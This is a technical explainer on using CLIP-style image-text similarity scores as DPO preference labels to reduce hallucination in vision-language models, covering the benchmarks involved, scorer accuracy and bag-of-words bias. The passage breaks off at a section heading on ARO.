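# Using CLIP-style similarity scores as preference labels to reduce hallucination in vision-language models

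## Image-text similarity, hallucination and preference training

A large vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, such as a description of a photograph or an answer to a question about it. Most open models join an image encoder to a language model with a few billion parameters, and all of them sometimes hallucinate, meaning they describe things that are not in the image. One family of remedies uses a second, much smaller model to detect these errors. The best-known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It takes an image and a sentence and returns only a number that measures how well they match.

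The large model (the *policy*, since it is the one being trained) generates several descriptions of an image, the small model (the *contrastive scorer*) scores each one, and further training makes the policy more likely to produce the high-scoring descriptions. How much hallucination this removes depends on which errors lower the score, which in turn depends on how the scorer was trained.

### How a contrastive scorer learns and scores

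A contrastive scorer consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a single vector, and the text encoder turns a sentence into another vector of the same length (512 numbers each in CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions). Neither network has access to the other's input, and the scorer compares the picture and sentence only by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

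Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$. Of these $N^2$ pairings, $N$ are real and $N^2-N$ are wrong. The loss on the image side is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

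This is the ordinary loss of a classifier that has to pick image $i$'s own caption out of the $N$ captions in the batch. A mirror-image term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ picks the right image for each caption, and the full loss is the average of the two. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns along with everything else, sets how much a small difference in cosine counts. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let $1/\tau$ rise above 100. At that cap, a caption whose cosine is 0.02 higher than a rival's gets $e^2$, or about 7.4 times, the rival's probability. (SigLIP, a later family of scorers, keeps the two encoders but replaces this softmax with a sigmoid loss.)

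The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image came with one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones, which belonged to other images. For a photograph of a black dog in an orange vest standing on grass, nearly all the wrong captions describe things like kitchens, streets and product shots, and the model can rule them out because they don't mention a dog. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) argue in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* that the model can succeed without learning the finer detail of the picture because the wrong pairs differ so much from the right one. The loss would reward telling "standing" from "sitting" only if the same batch included another dog in an orange vest, sitting down. This is a plausible source of bag-of-words bias, the tendency of such scorers to respond to which words occur and hardly at all to how they are combined.

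To use the trained model as a scorer, one embeds the image and a candidate text and takes the cosine, usually multiplied by 100. That product is the *similarity score*, and the difference in score between two responses to the same image is the *score gap*. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a named measure for judging captions without any human-written reference to compare them with:

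$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

where $c$ is the embedding of the caption and $v$ that of the image. They put the words "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. The factor of 2.5 is there for readability. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and the values they did see ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, so the factor stretches them over roughly 0 to 1. The formula itself allows anything up to 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out. A cosine of 0.30 is thus a similarity score of 30 and a CLIPScore of 0.75. For ranking captions of one image the choice of scale makes no difference.

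CLIP's text encoder can read only short texts. Radford and colleagues give its limit as 76 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the released models take 77, the figure in general use, including markers for the start and end of the text. That is plenty for a caption but far too little for the long descriptions that hallucination research tends to study. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced*, a 2026 paper on rebalancing vision and language, allows up to 512 new tokens for a detailed image description. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that invented objects frequently appear in the middle and later parts of a response. A scorer that cuts the text at its limit therefore discards much of what most needs checking, and it gives the same score to two descriptions that differ only after the cut.

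### Kinds of hallucination, on one photograph

The example of the dog in the vest comes from *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to insert three kinds of error into accurate captions. An *existence hallucination* names an absent object, an *attribute hallucination* gives a present object a wrong property, and a *relation hallucination* states a wrong relation or action. The table shows a shortened example of each and adds a fifth caption.

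| Caption | What is wrong | Form of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A black dog in an orange vest standing on grass | nothing | |
| A black dog in an orange vest standing on grass, with a small orange ball near its feet | existence | replacement |
| A dark brown dog in an orange vest standing on grass | attribute | replacement |
| A black dog in an orange vest sitting on grass | relation | replacement |
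| An orange dog in a black vest standing on grass | attribute | swap |

The last column groups the errors differently from the first distinction. A *replacement error* introduces a word that the correct caption lacks ("ball", "brown", "sitting"). A *swap error* uses the same words as the correct caption but attaches them to the wrong objects. A scorer that used only the set of words could in principle detect every replacement in the table, provided the new word fitted the picture worse than the old one. It could never detect the swap, because the first and last captions contain the same words and would therefore get the same score.

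Papers classify hallucinations differently, which matters when comparing results. Ouali and colleagues count "sitting" in place of "standing" as a relation error. Wang and colleagues treat what an animal is doing as an attribute, like its colour and number, and use "relation" only for whether two objects are in direct contact. A method that fixes the same mistakes could therefore improve on "relations" in one paper and on "attributes" in another.

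### Direct preference optimization, with a right and a wrong label

Once the scorer has ranked two responses to the same image and prompt, the higher becomes the preferred response $y_w$ and the lower the rejected response $y_l$. Together they form a *preference pair*. The standard way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text-only language models. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then trained the policy against it with reinforcement learning. DPO does the job with a single classification loss:

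$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big],\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and prompt, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally a copy of the policy from before training), and $\Delta(y)$ is the log-probability of a response $y$ under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. The logistic function is $\sigma$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the policy near the reference. The margin $m$ measures how far the policy has shifted, relative to the reference, towards the preferred response $y_w$ and away from the rejected response $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues show that each gradient update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so a pair counts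 for more when the policy has shifted towards the rejected response.

Take "standing" as the preferred caption and "sitting" as the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$ and some invented log-probabilities:

| Caption | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy after some training | $\beta$ × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| standing (preferred) | −21 | −19 | +0.2 |
| sitting (rejected) | −20 | −23 | −0.3 |

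The reference model gives the wrong caption a slightly higher probability than the correct one. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so $m=0$, the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$ and $\sigma(-m)$, which weights the pair's gradient, is 0.5. After some training, $m=0.2-(-0.3)=0.5$, the loss has fallen to 0.474 and the gradient weight to 0.378. The policy now makes the correct caption $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the wrong one.

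Now suppose the scorer gave "sitting" the higher score and so reversed the label. At the start of training, the update is the same size as before but in the opposite direction, so the policy learns to say "sitting". The mistake cannot be detected from the loss. A wrong label also has a larger effect the more the policy has already learned from other, correctly labelled pairs that the dog is standing. At the same point as in the table, the reversed pair has $m=-0.5$, a loss of 0.974 and a weight factor of 0.622, compared with 0.378 for a correctly labelled pair.

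How much damage a given error rate does follows from the same gradient. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of otherwise similar pairs carry reversed labels, and let $m$ now stand for the margin in favour of the truly correct caption. The average push towards that caption is proportional to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon-\sigma(m)$$

and it vanishes when $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$. With 20% of labels wrong, training comes to rest at $m=\log 4\approx1.39$, which is still on the right side. With half of them wrong it comes to rest at zero and the policy learns nothing about the matter, and beyond half it learns the error. Real pairs do not all share one margin, so this is an idealization, but it does suggest that a scorer's overall accuracy is the wrong thing to look at. A scorer that is right on 80% of all pairs could be nearly perfect on invented objects and no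 better than a coin toss on postures, and DPO would then teach the policy about the first and nothing about the second.

### The case for a small scorer

Preference labels can come from people or from a stronger model, and both cost money. In their survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one method that used 10,000 human-labelled samples for its reward model alone, and another that had GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, evaluate responses from 12 models. They call the cost of annotation a persistent problem. Their table of training losses lists CLIP-DPO, the method of Ouali and colleagues, under plain DPO, alongside several methods that get their labels from other sources. CLIP-DPO therefore uses the standard loss with a new source of labels.

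Ouali and colleagues object to using GPT-4V as a judge because it is paywalled, gives scores in coarse steps, and itself hallucinates. A similarity score needs no paid interface and varies continuously, so the size of the score gap can roughly indicate how clear-cut a pair is, although a scorer can also produce a large gap in the wrong direction. Ouali and colleagues also argue that contrastive scorers have been trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, more than open vision-language models have. Other methods rely less on the score, such as calibrated self-rewarding, which combines it with the policy's own likelihood for each response.

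Scoring a caption takes very little compute. With ViT-B/32, Hessel and colleagues scored roughly 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, a million captions would take a little over four hours. Larger scorers are slower but still need only one pass through each encoder, whereas a vision-language model that writes out a verdict runs once for every token it produces.

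The scorer's size relative to the policy varies considerably. Liu and colleagues list CLIP ViT-L/14 at 428 million parameters, about a sixteenth the size of a 7-billion-parameter policy. Their largest SigLIP scorer has 877 million. Ouali and colleagues labelled their data with a ViT-H/14 model, a design with about a billion parameters in its two encoders. The smallest policy they trained, MobileVLM-v2 1.7B, is less than twice that size. Results from pairs this close in size are weak evidence that a small model can correct a much larger one.

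### CHAIR, POPE and AMBER

Three measures recur in this literature, and they reward rather different things.

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) checks free descriptions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

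Lower CHAIR scores are better. CHAIR checks a caption for 80 kinds of object from the MSCOCO photograph collection, using a list of synonyms to match words to them ("player" counts as "person"), and compares the result with the objects that annotators outlined or mentioned in their own captions. In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples, the photograph shows a woman on a cell phone, and a captioning model's sentence adds a bench that is not there. The sentence names three objects and one is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. CHAIR takes no account of colours, postures or who wears what, so the captions with the dark brown dog, the sitting dog and the orange dog in the black vest would all get a perfect score of 0.

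CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) prompted the vision-language model LLaVA first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average length of its answers rose from 64.3 to 90.7, and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A policy can therefore improve its CHAIR score just by giving shorter answers.

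This instability led Li and colleagues to devise POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces description with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present. The other half name an absent object, chosen by *random* sampling, *popular* sampling (the most frequent objects in the dataset) or *adversarial* sampling (the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image). *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 500 images from each of three datasets and six questions per image under each sampling procedure, for a total of 27,000 questions. POPE, which tests only for the existence of objects, remains in use, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

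AMBER, by Wang and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It has 1,004 images with annotations for 337 kinds of object. For each image the model writes a description, which yields a CHAIR value and also a coverage value, the share of the annotated objects that the description mentions (a check on models that say little). The model then answers 14,216 yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations. The AMBER score is the mean of the two halves, with everything in percent:

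$$\text{AMBER score}=\tfrac12\big[(100-\text{CHAIR})+F_1\big]$$

$F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it depends on which answer counts as positive. The positive answer is "yes" on POPE and "no" on AMBER, so recall on AMBER is the share of questions with the true answer "no" that the model answers correctly. The choice makes a large difference for a model that always answers "yes", as early models nearly did. On POPE, such a model has perfect recall and 50% precision, which gives a respectable-looking $F_1$ of 66.7. Li and colleagues measured 66.68 for MultiModal-GPT. On AMBER, a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. One that always answers "no" has perfect recall there, which is why the benchmark also reports accuracy over all questions.

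For LLaVA-1.5 7B, a common policy in this work, Wang and colleagues report a CHAIR of 7.8 and an $F_1$ of 74.7, so the formula gives (92.2 + 74.7)/2, or 83.5 after rounding. The formula weights the two halves equally, but $F_1$ varies much more. Across the nine models in the original comparison, CHAIR ranged from 4.6 to 21.6 and $F_1$ from 18.9 to 87.4, so most of the difference between a good and a bad AMBER score comes from $F_1$, and so from how readily a model answers "no". Only about 12% of the questions test relations, compared with 35% for existence and 54% for attributes, and the description half tests only objects, so a policy could get every relation wrong and still improve its AMBER score.

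## Testing whether the scorer notices invented objects

A similarity score is useful as a label only if it falls when a caption names an object that is not in the image. Three studies from 2024 tested whether it does, and their results seem hard to reconcile. In one, CLIP scored the true caption above a version with an invented object 83% of the time. In another, a widely used CLIP model picked the true caption only 19% of the time. The third found that the score separates hallucinated sentences from correct ones well enough to guide a model as it generates text.

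### Errors that the policy finds likely

Before training anything, Ouali and colleagues checked whether CLIP could correct LLaVA-1.5 7B, one of the policies they later trained. They took 1,000 captions from a dataset of detailed image descriptions and had GPT-4 alter each one in the three ways shown earlier for the dog in the vest. The existence errors added something to the caption, like the small orange ball. Ouali and colleagues then used LLaVA to compute the likelihood of every caption and kept only the altered captions that were likelier than the original. That left 61 existence, 76 attribute and 119 relation errors.

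LLaVA's likelihoods are wrong on all of these pairs, so every pair the scorer gets right is a gain. CLIP gave the original caption the higher score in 83% of the existence cases. The lowest of the three rates was 59%, for either attributes or relations.

These samples are small. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the existence rate runs from about 72% to 91%, well above chance. For the rate of 59%, the interval runs from 48% to 70% if it belongs to the 76 attribute errors, and from just under 50% to 67% if it belongs to the 119 relation errors. Both intervals include 50%, so that rate is barely distinguishable from chance. Ouali and colleagues conclude that such models can provide a reliable training signal. That is a fair conclusion for invented objects, but a generous one for the error type at 59%.

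The filter also excluded the other 939 existence pairs, in which LLaVA already gave the original caption at least as high a likelihood as the other caption, so the probe did not test how CLIP ranks them. If CLIP also got 17% of these wrong, it would mislabel about 160 pairs that LLaVA got right, while correcting about 51 that LLaVA got wrong.

By that measure, LLaVA's likelihood looks more reliable, since it misranks only 6% of the existence pairs. But this probably understates its error rate, because GPT-4 introduced the errors by making captions longer, and longer text has a lower total likelihood whatever it describes, unless one corrects for length. Likelihood is also less useful for comparing two responses that the policy generated itself, because both are already likely under the policy.

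### One true caption among 28

Liu and colleagues built a much stricter test, OHD-Caps (from "object hallucination detection"). It has 500 test images from each of three captioned collections: COCO, Flickr30K and the part of NoCaps that shows objects outside COCO's categories. Each image comes with one true caption and 27 altered ones, and a scorer succeeds only if it scores the true caption highest. Random guessing succeeds 3.6% of the time.

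To make the altered captions, Liu and colleagues first used a segmentation model, SEEM, to list the objects in each image. They then used each of POPE's sampling procedures (random, popular and adversarial) to pick three objects that were not in the image. GPT-4 inserted the three objects from each procedure into the caption one at a time, in pairs and all together, which gives 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 captions per procedure and 21 in total. For the remaining six captions, GPT-4 removed one or two of three objects that were in the image.

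Removing an object from a true caption does not always produce a hallucination. One true caption reads "A person on a snowboard weaves down a mountain slope", and removing the person gives "A snowboard glides down the mountain slope", which is a poorer description but hardly a hallucination. Where the caption never mentioned the object to be removed, GPT-4 changed something else, in one example turning two cans of Red Bull into three bottles of green tea. A scorer can therefore fail on OHD-Caps without favouring an invented object. Some of the inserted objects may also be in the picture, since an automatic segmenter can miss objects.

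| Scorer | COCO | Flickr30K | NoCaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| DFN2B CLIP L/14 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 23.2 | 32.9 |
| SigLIP SoViT-400m | 50.8 | 41.4 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
| BLIP, 14M images | 51.4 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 47.1 |
| BLIP2 | 62.6 | 42.2 | 41.2 | 48.7 |

The figures are the percentage of images for which each scorer ranked the true caption first, without training on the benchmark. Fine-tuning on similar captions raises them a great deal. With 1,500 images, the averages are accurate to within two or three points. The two L/14 models have the same number of parameters, but the one trained on more carefully filtered data scores far higher. More data doesn't always raise the score. A version of BLIP trained on 129 million images scored 36.7%, ten points below the version trained on 14 million.

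For BLIP and BLIP2, Liu and colleagues used the matching heads, which, unlike the contrastive scorers discussed so far, process image and text together to estimate whether they match. Using these heads seems to help, but BLIP2 still fails on more than half of the images, and it has 3.4 billion parameters, about half as many as a 7B policy.

Nearly every scorer does worst on NoCaps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its unfamiliar kinds of object. This explanation fits scorers fine-tuned on COCO well, but it fits the original CLIP less well because CLIP was trained on data from across the web. Liu and colleagues note that they call NoCaps "out-of-domain" relative to their own fine-tuning, not CLIP's pre-training. Perhaps the objects in NoCaps are also rarer in web captions, but the benchmark doesn't test that. A scorer that looks adequate on COCO photographs may be much worse on pictures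 of less common objects.

### What 19% means for a single pair

A preference label compares two captions, so what matters for training is how often the scorer gets a single pair right. Suppose for the moment that the 27 comparisons on each image are equally hard and independent of each other. If the true caption wins each one with probability $p$, it wins all of them with probability $p^{27}$, and

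$$p^{27}=0.19\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=0.19^{1/27}\approx 0.94$$

So CLIP ViT-L/14, which fails on four images out of five, would be right on 94% of pairs. Converting from images to pairs is correct, but 94% is too high because the comparisons are not independent. The true caption takes part in all 27. If its wording is odd, or if CLIP's image encoder has missed the main subject, its score is low in every comparison, so the errors are concentrated on the same images.

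A scorer that assigned random numbers would win half of its pairs. If the comparisons were independent, it would win all 27 about once in 134 million images, but they aren't, so it wins all 27 once in 28 images.

A better model gives every caption its own random noise. Let the scores of the altered captions follow a normal distribution, and let the true caption's score follow the same distribution shifted upwards by $d$ standard deviations. Then

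$$P(\text{first of 28})=\int\varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{27}\,dx,\qquad P(\text{right on one pair})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. A success rate of 19% requires $d\approx1.0$, which corresponds to 76% of pairs.

| Scorer | First of 28 | Right per pair, independent comparisons | Right per pair, independent noise per caption |
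|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 3.6% | 88% | 50% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 19.0% | 94% | 76% |
| SigLIP SoViT-400m | 39.6% | 97% | 88% |
| BLIP2 | 48.7% | 97% | 92% |

The last column is still an idealization because it treats all altered captions as equally hard, although a caption with three random objects must usually be easier to reject than one with a single object that suits the scene. The altered captions also share most of their wording, so their scores rise and fall together. Without any such assumptions, a 19% success rate is consistent with a per-pair accuracy anywhere from 19% to 97%. It would be 19% if all 27 altered captions outscored the correct one in every failure, and 97% if only one did.

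Still, 76% falls within the 72% to 91% interval for existence errors in the CLIP-DPO probe, so the two results are compatible. A scorer can rank the true caption above a version with an invented object in roughly four pairs out of five, yet fail on four images out of five when the true caption competes with 27 wrong ones at once. The result with 27 wrong captions is relevant when one generates many responses per image and keeps the highest-scoring one, because each additional flawed response is another chance for an error to score highest.

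### Sentences that the policy wrote itself

GPT-4 wrote the errors in both of those tests, but in *Seeing is Believing*, Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024) used errors that vision-language models made themselves. They asked InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5 (all with language models of about 7 billion parameters) for detailed descriptions of 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from the out-of-domain part of NoCaps. They then split the descriptions into sentences and used CHAIR's procedure to mark each one as hallucinated or correct.

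They then measured how well the similarity score separates hallucinated sentences from correct ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so random guessing gives 50%. For comparison, they also tested the policy's own likelihood for each sentence, corrected for length. The similarity score generally did better, most clearly in later sentences, where all three policies hallucinated more and the likelihood became less informative.

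This evidence is the closest to actual use, but it has limits. A sentence is marked correct if its only invented objects are outside CHAIR's list (for NoCaps, a separate list of 90 broad kinds). AUROC also compares sentences about different images, whereas both descriptions in a preference pair are of the same image. Preference pairs could be easier to label correctly, since some images get high scores whatever the caption, and Ouali and colleagues found the highest scores on pictures of text. They could also be harder, since two descriptions of one image tend to be alike. An AUROC therefore cannot be read directly as a rate of correct labels.

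Deng and colleagues also use the score in a method they call CLIP-guided decoding. The policy samples three possible next sentences for each of up to three unfinished descriptions. The method then keeps the three extended descriptions with the highest weighted sum of average similarity score (weight 0.99) and length-corrected likelihood (weight 0.01).

With SigLIP as the scorer, the share of LLaVA-1.5's COCO descriptions that contained an invented object fell from 44.7% to 29.7%, and the share of invented objects among all those mentioned fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The descriptions were only slightly shorter (77 words instead of 80) and covered slightly fewer of the objects in the image (79.0% instead of 81.3%), so brevity probably explains little of the improvement. When the same search ran without the similarity score, 45.1% of descriptions contained an invented object, no better than with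 ordinary decoding. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the method did worse than ordinary decoding at spatial awareness, which Deng and colleagues attribute to CLIP's poor grasp of relations. The method also takes 19 seconds per image, compared with 4 for ordinary decoding. A policy trained on the score would need scoring only while someone built its training data.

When Deng and colleagues replaced SigLIP with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, the share of descriptions with an invented object still fell, to 32.8%. That CLIP model picks the true caption for only 23.3% of images on OHD-Caps, far fewer than SigLIP, yet as a guide it achieved about four-fifths of SigLIP's improvement. This is probably because the candidates in guided decoding are whole alternative sentences, which can mention quite different things, so the scorer does not have to detect one wrong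 word in an otherwise identical caption. It also chooses again at every sentence. Preference pairs are usually built from two independently sampled responses to the same prompt, which resemble these candidates more than they do the near-copies in OHD-Caps.

### Why an added object can raise the score

An average error rate would matter less if the errors were random. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, report a pattern in them. When the original CLIP chose a wrong caption on OHD-Caps, it tended to choose one with additional objects. For a picture of a woman and two children playing with a tennis racquet in the street, it chose a caption that also mentioned a car and a chair. (A CLIP model fine-tuned on OHD-Caps made a different sort of mistake and chose a caption with two dogs and a frisbee. A variant that averages the scores of the full caption and its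 separate nouns chose correctly.)

On its own, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because 21 of the 27 wrong captions are insertions. A scorer that picked one of the wrong captions at random would also choose an insertion 78% of the time.

*Half-truths Break Similarity-based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested this by appending a plausible but false object or relation to correct descriptions. On COCO, CLIP gave the correct, shorter description the higher score only 40.6% of the time, and 32.9% when the added detail was a relation. A false addition therefore raised the score more often than it lowered it.

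Kargi and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which matches whole captions to images without checking their parts. The cosine has no separate term for each object named, so a false word carries no fixed penalty. It changes the direction of the caption's vector, and the score rises if the new direction is closer to that of the image's vector. Adding "chair" to a caption for a kitchen without chairs may well raise the score, because captions of similar kitchens often contain the word. The amount of detail also affects the score. Xu (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero Shot Recognition with Vision Language Models*, found that bare labels and overly detailed captions often scored lower than captions with a suitable amount of detail and a small error. If a correct caption is less detailed than the scorer's training captions, adding almost any plausible detail could raise its score.

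This might also explain why CLIP did so much better in the CLIP-DPO probe, where it rejected 83% of the added objects. The captions there were already detailed (the one about the dog has two sentences), so one more object added little detail. This is a guess, because the two studies also selected their examples differently and may have used different versions of CLIP.

For training, the consequences are serious. Take two descriptions of the kitchen that are identical except that one adds the chair. If the scorer favours the longer one, the pair gets a reversed label. Suppose that happens at the rate Kargi and colleagues measured, so that 59.4% of the labels on such pairs are wrong. By the formula given earlier, training comes to rest at a margin of

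$$m=\log\frac{0.406}{0.594}\approx-0.38$$

With $\beta=0.1$, this makes the odds of the version with the chair, relative to the true one, about 45 times what they were under the reference model. At the 83% accuracy of the CLIP-DPO probe, the margin would instead settle at +1.59, which favors the true version. Real pairs vary more than this, but a scorer can evidently help or harm depending on whether the two responses differ in how much they mention.

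The bias may not appear in every use of the score. CLIP-guided decoding produced descriptions slightly shorter than ordinary ones. It averages over sentences, so an extra sentence raises the similarity term only if it scores above the average of those before it. However, adding an object within a sentence could still raise the score undeservedly.

### Testing a scorer on one's own policy

Published accuracies depend on the policy, the images and the method used to create the errors, so it is worth testing the scorer on the mistakes it will score in practice. The following procedure combines the designs above.

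1. Have the policy write several descriptions of a few hundred images that come with object annotations. Use the same prompts and sampling settings as for the preference data, and keep these images out of training and out of the final evaluation.

2. Find the invented objects. CHAIR can do this automatically, and Compagnoni et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs*, already rank pairs of completions for DPO by the number of objects it marks as hallucinated. It needs annotated images, which is why a similarity score remains attractive for everything else. Check a hundred or so sentences by eye, since CHAIR misses objects outside its list. As an outside comparison, *AlignBench* (2025) offers 89,000 sentences labelled correct, incorrect or unknown.

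3. For each sentence with an invented object, write one version without the object and another with a true detail of similar length in its place. Score all three. Comparing the original with the shortened version tests for the bias towards additions, and comparing it with the true detail tests whether the scorer can tell a false object from a real one. If the true and the false detail raise the score of the shortened sentence by about the same amount, the scorer is responding to the amount of detail.

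4. Collect pairs of complete responses to the same image in which one has fewer invented objects than the other. These are closest to the pairs that training will use. Drop or split any response that exceeds the scorer's token limit.

5. Calculate how often the more accurate text gets the higher score, separately for additions, replacements and complete responses, and within the last group for pairs of similar and of different length. Include the pairs that the policy's own likelihood already ranks correctly, because a wrong label does harm there too. To tell an accuracy of 60% from a coin toss four times out of five takes about 200 pairs in each group, more than any error type had in the CLIP-DPO probe. If several pairs come from one image, resample whole images when computing the confidence interval.

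6. Use the scorer only for groups in which the lower end of the interval is clearly above 50%. If it passes on replacements and fails on additions, pair only responses of similar length that mention about the same number of objects, or try another scorer.

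## Testing whether the scorer notices wrong attributes, relations and word order

When a policy invents an object, it usually adds a word that fits the image badly. Wrong attributes and relations are harder to detect because every word in the caption may still fit the image. For example, a caption can give a dog the colour of its vest, or put a cup to the left of a plate when it is on the right. Such errors lower the similarity score only if the score depends on more than which words the caption contains, and contrastive training does little to make a scorer learn more than that.

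### Matching words is enough to lower the loss

In a training batch, nearly every wrong caption belongs to an unrelated image, so the words alone usually identify the right one. Suppose a scorer ignores word order but is otherwise perfect. Its loss rises only when the batch contains another caption with the same words in a different order. The two captions then get equal scores and a probability of one half each, and the loss for that image is log 2, or 0.69. If this happens to one image in 10,000, the average loss is about 0.00007, so learning word order can hardly lower it.

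Contrastive training optimizes a model to pick the right caption from a large collection. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) measured how much word order contributes to performance on this task. They shuffled the words of every caption in the COCO test set, which has 5,000 images, and counted how often CLIP ViT-B/32 still ranked a right caption first. The rate fell from 50.3% to 34.1%. On Flickr30K, with 1,000 images, it fell from 78.4% to 58.7%. CLIP therefore kept about two-thirds of its accuracy on COCO and three-quarters on Flickr30K. The drop suggests that CLIP makes some use of word order, though part of the drop may arise because the text encoder saw few scrambled sentences in training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that ignoring order is a shortcut that training on ordinary data does little to prevent.

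### A caption as a sum of word vectors

A toy model makes the consequence exact. Let each content word $w$ have its own vector $e_w$ of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The embedding of a caption with $n$ content words is the sum of their vectors, divided by $\sqrt n$ so that it also has length 1. Write $v_w=v\cdot e_w$ for the component of the image embedding $v$ along the word $w$. The cosine is then

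$$\cos(c,v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{w\in c}v_w$$

A swap error leaves this sum, and so the score, exactly as it was. A replacement error that puts the word $b$ where $a$ should be lowers the cosine by

$$\frac{v_a-v_b}{\sqrt n}$$

The caption of the dog in the vest has six content words. Their components, invented for illustration, are 0.60 for "dog", 0.40 each for "black", "orange" and "vest", 0.34 for "grass" and 0.10 for "standing". Three words that don't belong have components, also invented, of 0.15 for "brown", 0.08 for "sitting" and 0.06 for "cat".

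| Caption | Similarity score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A black dog in an orange vest standing on grass | 91.4 | |
| "cat" for "dog" | 69.4 | 22.0 |
| "brown" for "black" | 81.2 | 10.2 |
| "sitting" for "standing" | 90.6 | 0.8 |
| An orange dog in a black vest standing on grass | 91.4 | 0 |

Real similarity scores are nearer 30, but only the differences matter here. The drop for a replacement depends on how much more closely the image embedding aligns with the right word than with the wrong one. If the image encoder encodes little about posture, "sitting" barely lowers the score, even though it is a new word. So a scorer can miss a replacement as well as a swap, but for a different reason.

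The toy model also reproduces the bias towards additions. A false extra word raises the score whenever its component is more than about half the average component of the words already in the caption. In this example, that threshold is about 0.18.

CLIP's text encoder is a transformer that takes in the position of each word, so swapping words in a caption changes the score a little. How often the correct caption scores higher has to be measured.

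### What becomes of the label

In the toy model, keeping only preference pairs with a score gap of at least one point removes the pairs with the orange dog and the sitting dog from the training data, so the policy learns nothing from either. Without a threshold, both pairs stay in. The label on the swap pair then depends on tiny differences unrelated to the picture and is right half the time. By the earlier formula for reversed labels, the margin for such pairs settles at zero.

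The problem is worse when a policy samples two responses independently, because they will rarely differ only by a swap. Suppose one response correctly names five objects but swaps the colours of two, while the other names three objects and makes no mistakes. The scorer will likely give the first a higher score because it has more matching words, and the gap will likely be wide enough to pass any threshold. DPO then raises the probability of the whole response, including the swapped colours.

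### Swapped captions in ARO

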